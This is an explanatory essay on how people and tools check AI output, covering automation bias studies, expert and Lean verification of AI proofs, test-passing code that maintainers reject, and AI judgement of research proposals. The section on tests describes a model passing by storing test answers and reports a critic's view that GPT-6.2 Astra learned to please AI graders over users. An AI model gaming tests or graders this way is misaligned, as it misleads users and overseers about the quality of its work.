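Asking the AI for its reasons does not always help. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on over-reliance, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when an answer is easier to check than to work out. A passenger can trace a suggested train route on a map and see whether it reaches the right town. But if an AI explains why a shadow on a scan is harmless, a layperson lacks the knowledge to check the explanation. Explanations can mislead doctors too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they sometimes increased users' trust in wrong recommendations.

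### What the output leaves out

A checker also has to notice what is missing, and nothing in the text points to it. On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist posted a paper that set out a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shared it. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Oppenheim (2026) checked the paper against the problems that had stalled the same approach in the 1980s. He found that it sidesteps a few of them and either assumes away the rest or doesn't mention them.

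One difficulty Oppenheim describes is that the order in which physicists write certain quantities makes no difference in Einstein's theory but does in quantum theory, so the same recipe can produce several incompatible theories. Another is that the finished theory may not agree with Einstein's where it should. A reader could check every equation in such a paper without knowing that these questions needed an answer. Oppenheim's post is one critic's reading, written within a day or so. But he also calls the paper's author a serious physicist, so if Oppenheim is right, an expert's involvement was not enough to prevent these problems.

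Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya faced the same difficulty whenever the AI gave a green tick to a visit that contained an error, because nothing on the screen showed them the error.

Experts can find value that others missed in AI output, as well as faults. On 24 November OpenAI published a long AI-written proof about how fast computers can multiply matrices. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one of its intermediate steps solved a different problem, open since the early 1970s. The step shows that the number of components a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list does. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result, and that Zamir couldn't tell whether anyone there had noticed it.

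### Accepting wrong advice

People who know enough to spot an error may still let it through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure this bias, which is to record a person's answer before and after they see the AI's and count how often a correct first answer changes to the AI's wrong one. The count excludes people whose first answer was already wrong.

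*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. For each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

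| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience improved readers' accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right, but by almost 26 when it was wrong. A hospital that compared its junior and senior readers only on cases the AI got right would conclude that it had little need for senior staff. Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI was wrong.

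No clinic would buy a product that was wrong this often, and readers might be more careful with real patients, but other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group followed it less often, which may be due to their training or to the kind of people the academy admits.

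Effort matters as well as knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Part of an expert's advantage may be that she can correct an error quickly, while a novice would first have to find the right answer.

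Automation bias may be weaker at work than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on the kind of task they do at work. Those that found the bias often recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. When those studies did use experts and realistic tasks, the evidence for the bias was much weaker.

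*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a hospital trial, also found no sign that doctors blindly copied the chatbot's assessments. Some patients talked to the chatbot before they saw a specialist, and the researchers could do little better than guess from the doctors' notes which patients had done so. The trial is weaker evidence that doctors checked the assessments carefully, because doctors who ignored them would have produced the same result.

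The most practical remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It uses up some of the time AI was supposed to save, and it works only for someone who can reach an answer alone.

### Asking the question

Knowledge of the field also matters when describing the problem to the AI, before there is any output to check. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. The models received the whole case at once, learned about it by talking to a simulated patient, or talked to a simulated patient whose thinking was biased. A man who is sure that his chest pain is indigestion, for instance, may describe what he ate and forget to mention the pain in his arm. Each model did about equally well in the first two versions, within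 six percentage points, but all six did markedly worse with the biased patients. The drop therefore came from the patients' misunderstanding of their situation rather than from the conversation itself.

These patients were software, and real people may behave differently. But in the study of chatbot users that Ranji cites, members of the public also left out important details. A doctor who asks about a patient knows which details to include and notices when the answer doesn't fit those details.

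Follow-up questions take knowledge too. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described getting a wrong answer from GPT-5 on a problem in quantum computing. He told the model how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it gave him something useful. He concluded that AI could help if you "otherwise know what you're doing". Someone who couldn't say what was wrong with the first answer would have had to stop there or believe it.

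Better models have since weakened this argument in mathematics, where they now need much less guidance. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) discloses that GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture under study "with very limited interaction". A person still had to pick a conjecture worth disproving, but that takes far less time than coaching the model through a proof.

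### How experts checked the spanning tree proof

In November 2026 three computer scientists checked an AI's answer to a problem about minimum spanning trees that had been open for decades. If an engineer has to connect a set of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. Computers can find one very fast, but researchers wanted an algorithm that runs in linear time, which means that doubling the number of possible links at most roughly doubles the work.

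They had come very close. An algorithm that makes random choices could already do it. The best one without random choices took linear time multiplied by a factor that grows so slowly it stays below five for any network anyone could build. University of Alberta course notes from autumn 2025 list the remaining gap as an open problem, and Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on it.

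On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In their account, quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

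A programmer could not have replaced them by running the algorithm, because the claim covers every possible network, including ones too large to exist, and only a proof can establish it. Checking a single answer is easy, since computer scientists have known for more than thirty years how to test in linear time whether a given tree is the cheapest, as University of Illinois lecture notes explain. But a million correct answers don't prove that the next one will be correct. Timing the program wouldn't help either, because the old algorithm was already within a factor of five of linear time on any real network. If the new one ran faster, the programmer couldn't tell whether it had removed that factor or merely run on a faster machine.

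To verify such a proof, a reader has to confirm that each step follows, that the earlier theorems it uses establish the results it relies on, and that the time limit holds even for unusual networks. A proof checker such as Lean can do much of this, but only after someone has translated the argument into the checker's formal language and stated the claim correctly.

Experts who simplify an AI's proof can find a general idea that the AI used without stating it. Astra's first disproof in *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* was complicated and followed no clear general method. The researchers reworked it many times, mainly in discussion with one another, until they found the general technique behind it. They wrote a short version of the proof from scratch, then gave the technique to Astra, which used it to find a stronger result.

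The work isn't always divided so clearly between people and AI. For *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026), Astra found the proof and helped simplify it, and the researchers verified and rewrote the result. In all three cases, the researchers are the only source for who did what. They don't report how many errors they found or how many hours they spent, so nobody can work out a detection rate from these papers.

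Few physicists are qualified to check proofs at this level. OpenAI announced a major step on the Yang-Mills problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the physics of subatomic particles, on 26 October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied with the proof on 10 November. AI can produce proofs faster than such a committee can check them.

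### When an expert makes the result worse

Many organisations respond to AI's errors by keeping an expert in the loop. The best-known evidence against relying on this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people without it, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In many of the experiments, the AI would have done better still if nobody had overruled it.

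The average combines two opposite patterns. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results less accurate than the AI's own. Two of the experiments show this difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
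| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The likely reason is that judging when to overrule the AI takes much the same knowledge as doing the task. People who know birds can tell which of the AI's answers look wrong, while those who barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews are also poor at deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

All the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and in most of them people chose among fixed answers. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks such as writing, where combinations of people and AI did better. The finding is therefore about older AI and a narrow kind of work, although the explanation for it doesn't depend on the model's age.

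Dratsch's figures give a rough idea of how accurate an AI has to be before a checker does harm. When the AI's suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 82.3% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, about 80% of their ratings would be correct, far below the AI alone. They would improve on the AI only if it were wrong more than 28% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists only if it were wrong more than half the time. Radiologists would presumably learn to trust a more accurate system, so the real thresholds should be lower. But people can learn this only if somebody tells them whether their overrides were right, which rarely happens.

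Newer trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which GPT-4 alone did well on written cases, but doctors who could use it did not reason significantly better than doctors with ordinary reference works. A later trial found a modest improvement. The gains may be larger when doctors have some training in AI, or when the software fits the way they work.

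Experts still beat AI at some tasks. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave human experts and a leading model a data analysis task that required writing code. The experts did better on average, and their results varied less. Variation matters in choosing a checker because an expert who is usually worse than an AI may still improve its work if the AI occasionally makes disastrous errors and she corrects only those. If she routinely corrects small things too, she may do more harm than good.

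So it helps a manager to know who is more accurate on this kind of case. To find out, the manager can score the staff, the AI, and the staff with the AI on the same sample of old cases with known outcomes. If the AI alone does best, the experts' time is better spent auditing a sample of its work and handling the cases that are hard for it. The Swedish breast-screening trial used its radiologists in a similar way.

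### Why novices often gain most

AI often helps novices most, even if they are worse at catching errors. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the weaker half of the consultants also improved far more than the stronger half on tasks that suited GPT-4.

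Novices have more to gain from AI help because their unaided work is slower and contains more errors. Customer support also suits novices using AI because a customer whose problem persists will complain within minutes. The consultants had no such feedback on the case that GPT-4 got wrong. A firm might therefore give AI to its newest staff first and still need senior people to check work whose errors surface late.

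### Where new experts come from

Experts learned to recognise bad work by doing a lot of work themselves, much of it routine. If AI does that work instead, people may lose skills they already have through lack of practice, and beginners may never acquire them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) is the most discussed evidence on experienced staff. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to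 explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no control group of comparable centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with AI, the detection rate afterwards was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although that difference could easily be chance. Since trials generally find that AI raises detection, either the doctors lost a lot of skill in three months, or the patients and workload had changed, or both. A change in patients and workload seems at least as likely as such a large loss of skill.

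Randomised evidence on beginners is more worrying. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The quiz came straight after a single task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last. Participants who asked the AI to explain things, instead of just taking its code, learned more.

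The design of the tool also affects how much people learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, some of whom were given AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than classmates without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students with the ordinary chatbot had not noticed that they were learning less. *Trusting the Tool* cites a similar finding for office work, where people with fluent AI help felt that they understood a subject well but had learned the least.

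Medical teachers have the same worry about trainees who have to decide fast. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that structured AI help can improve a trainee's diagnosis on the spot, but its convenience may discourage trainees from considering other diagnoses themselves. A teaching hospital could have trainees write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and treat some patients without it. Both would slow the hospital down, and the benefit would go to patients the trainees see years later, possibly somewhere else. A hospital under pressure therefore has little reason to do either.

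Research already faces a version of this problem. Russell Impagliazzo helped to propose a famous hypothesis about the limits of computing, which AI disproved in autumn 2026, and he is now helping to organise an independent review of the result. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he explains that the same researchers used to solve problems and do the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people the rest, "until next year, when AI progresses further". Today's verifiers learned to verify by solving problems, and a student who only verifies may not become as good at it.

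Losing the skill of checking AI output would matter little if AI soon needed no human checkers. Whether an employer can safely stop training beginners therefore depends partly on when general AI arrives. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, a student who starts medical school now may never be needed as a checker. If general AI arrives in 2050, the LEAP panel's median date, a specialist who is 45 today will be 69 by then, and her hospital will have needed a successor for several years.

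## Which AI outputs can be checked without an expert?

A person who doesn't know a field can check an AI's output if a program can test it or if there is a correct version to compare it with. Formal proofs fit this description best, followed by copies of existing software and then new software with good tests. Even then, someone who knows the field has to check that the test matches what people wanted. Nobody has such a test for research plans, and AI models have so far been poor at judging them.

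### Why checking can be easier than producing

It takes a while to find two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Proofs are similar. If a proof has 20 steps and a mathematician could try ten plausible moves at each, she has 10^20 sequences to search, but someone checking the finished proof has to look at only 20 steps.

Checking loses this advantage when the checker has to look for what may have been left out. An AI can draft a contract in a minute, but to confirm that it has no loophole, a lawyer has to think of every way someone might exploit it. The table ranks some kinds of work by how much effort they take to check, starting with the least.

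| Kind of work | What can check it | What still takes knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A proof checker | Reading the formal statement of the theorem |
| A copy of an existing program | Comparison with the original | Judging whether people can maintain the code |
| New software | Tests | Choosing the tests and reviewing the code |
| A machine-learning experiment | A score, sometimes after days of computing | Deciding whether the score measures anything useful |
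| A research proposal | Other researchers, who often disagree | All of it |

### What Lean can and cannot confirm

A person or an AI writes a claim and a proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. To conclude that 17 times n is odd, for example, the proof has to name a theorem, such as "the product of two odd numbers is odd", and supply proofs that 17 and n are both odd. The kernel confirms that the theorem has been proved and that it needs exactly those two facts. If any step doesn't fit, the kernel rejects the proof, however fluent or plausible the argument sounds.

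Levent Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Volunteers confirmed the proof in one day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library). The volunteers worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before the announcement.

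Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem, which Lean can't confirm. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short version that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This slip would soon come to light, because no valid proof of the statement can exist. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an AI could prove it and seem to have solved the real problem.

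The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because people had already written and vetted its formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that work. Other formal statements take far more reading to check. Buzzard found that a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relied on over 10,000 lines of new definitions.

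He next asks whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. Checking this takes a large computer but no knowledge of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, which needed about 100 gigabytes of memory according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The volunteers then had to check that the AI had not changed a definition or added an assumption somewhere in the 17 million lines of code, which could make a false proof look valid. They stated the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

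Finally, Lean itself might have a bug. Its kernel has had at least one that could have let a false proof through, which the developers fixed within four hours of finding it. So the volunteers exported the proof to a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through other checkers. One took 27 minutes 42 seconds and another 3 minutes 15 seconds, 新智元 reports. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these checkers are written in different languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

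Of these checks, only checking the statement takes mathematical knowledge, and people can do it before an AI starts work. A reader who sees that a result is "checked in Lean" should still find out which statement Lean checked. In October OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

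A valid proof can also be badly written. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called his own code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also said he was joking when he gave the figure, repeated in news reports, of 250,000 pages for a readable version. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be certain it was correct. The volunteers announced their result a few hours later, and it answers the doubt about correctness. The complaint about understanding still stands, because mathematicians want to learn from a proof, and a checker can't help them do that.

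### Tests, copies and code that people would accept

Most software has no formal proof of correctness. Programmers instead write tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests can only catch faults that show up on those inputs.

An existing program makes a much better test, because it supplies the right answer for any input. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of an old video game have an even stricter check. They try to write readable code that turns into the same machine instructions as the finished game, and a computer can compare the two versions byte by byte. If they match, the new code does what the original did, and someone who has never played the game can confirm it. The comparison can't show whether the new code has sensible names and a clear structure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*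 found AI especially good at copying existing software ("SWE" means software engineering).

Readable structure matters to the people who later change the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI to fix real faults. They didn't know which changes came from AI and which from people. METR then compared their decisions with the results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores such fixes by running tests.

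The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for inconsistency among reviewers, who accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. OpenAI warns that a test written for one particular fix may also reject a different fix that works, though METR found this for only one of the 27 faults it examined.

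The gap can widen when a model is optimized to pass the test. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that calculates sales tax and supplies ten examples. A model could pass by storing the ten answers, and the owner would find out only when a sale didn't match any of the examples. Keeping some examples secret prevents this, but a model can also learn in training what graders tend to reward. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, and most of the user feedback he collected was negative.

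### Choosing between research proposals

Nobody can check a research proposal by running a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI judges proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI. It had to use experienced researchers' opinions as the right answers, and those opinions proved to be an unreliable standard.

Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements they felt most confident about. Some of the early disagreement had trivial causes, such as misreading a proposal.

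For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the results don't show that any model, except perhaps Fable 5, can choose better than chance.

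A model can do well on other tests and still have poor judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance at choosing between proposals.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities a model gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Better instructions might prevent some of these errors.

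A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong thought neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The researchers may also have been wrong about which proposals were better, since nobody carried them out.

AI does much better at research that a computer can score. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, and measured their success with benchmarks. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than those that didn't.

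### AI reviewers and shared errors

A person who can't check an AI's work can ask another AI to check it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, says he regularly gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling whether the argument is correct, because different models' errors aren't independent.

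Suppose three AI reviewers each catch 80% of the errors in a piece of work. If they miss errors independently, all three overlook only 0.8% of them. Now suppose every model overlooks a tenth of the errors, and each reviewer independently catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 80%, but the three together overlook just over 10%, and adding a hundred more reviewers would barely help. A user who sees three approvals can't tell which case she is in.

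AI models could easily miss the same errors, since they learn from much of the same text with similar methods. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful alongside a person or a set of tests than alongside another AI. Lean's proof checkers are safer to combine because they follow fixed rules and were written by different programmers.

An AI reviewer can still be useful for deciding what to read first. *IDEAlign* (2026) compared several automatic ways of judging open-ended answers about education with experts' ratings. A language model judge did best but fell short of the experts, so the study recommends using it to sort work before human review. An AI's objection is often more useful than its approval, because a person can check the specific step it objects to.

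### Why easily checked tasks can mislead a forecast

Trends in AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, are measured mostly on tasks that a computer can score. In a March 2026 post, Redwood Research estimated that the horizon at a 50% success rate was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks, and considered more than 100 times plausible. The post's author had expected it to be about four times longer.

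METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, so scoring alone can't explain the gap. Redwood's main explanation is that on the easiest tasks, the AI can check its own work as it goes. It writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats this for as long as its budget lasts, so most mistakes do little lasting damage. Companies can also train models on such tasks more easily. On other tasks, a developer can score the final result, but the AI can't tell while working whether its approach is right. Redwood thinks AI performance drops more when the AI loses this ability to check itself than when checking becomes even harder after that.

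Horizons on these tasks may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that always notices and repairs its mistakes could in principle finish a task of any length. Long horizons are therefore a poor guide to reliability. Redwood expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days.

A 20-fold gap in horizons equals 4.3 doublings, or 17 months if horizons double every four months. A forecaster who started from easily checked tasks would give a date 17 months earlier than one who started from METR's set, even if both required the same horizon. Horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's set, so a forecaster who started from those tasks would give a date 21 to 24 months later than one who started from easily checked tasks.

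The gap between checkable work and other work would be much larger if AI's judgement also improved more slowly. Redwood suspects that judgement in fields with little targeted training depends mainly on pretraining, which advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. An improvement that takes three years on checkable work would then take six to nine years on other work.

Redwood nevertheless raised its probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, partly because AI companies can use this skill to build research tools and run small experiments. But most AI research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. When the post's author set AI to work on two large software projects, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard problem in AI research,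 it made only about a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

Redwood thought in March that AI was at least several years from matching top experts at using costly experiments efficiently. By October that estimate looked too cautious, at least for problems with a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended machine-learning problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same result. A separate AI wrote all the code for the models, so that only their choice of experiments counted. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

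TasteVal supplied the problems, whereas TASTE tested judgement about which problems and plans were worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with what scientists later published and found that AI matched researchers on broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approach. AI can therefore be better than experts at running a research project and still be a poor judge of which project to run.

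Even when outputs have a clear score, the trend depends on what is measured. Leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025 by Sherburn's measure of computing efficiency, a rate that would multiply the advantage 16-fold in a year. It doubles only every 14.6 months, or grows 1.8-fold in a year, when measured by the quality of the models' final results on the same problems.
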